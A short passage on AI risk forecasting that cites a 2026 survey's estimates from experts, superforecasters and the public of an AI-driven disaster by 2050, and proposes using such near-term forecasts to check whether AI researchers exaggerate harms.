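
Forecasts of smaller disasters may give a better factor for AI. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. Both expert groups gave an even chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2035. These questions will have answers while the forecasters are still working, and with enough answers we could tell whether people who study AI exaggerate its harms. Applying that factor to a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would take a further judgement.
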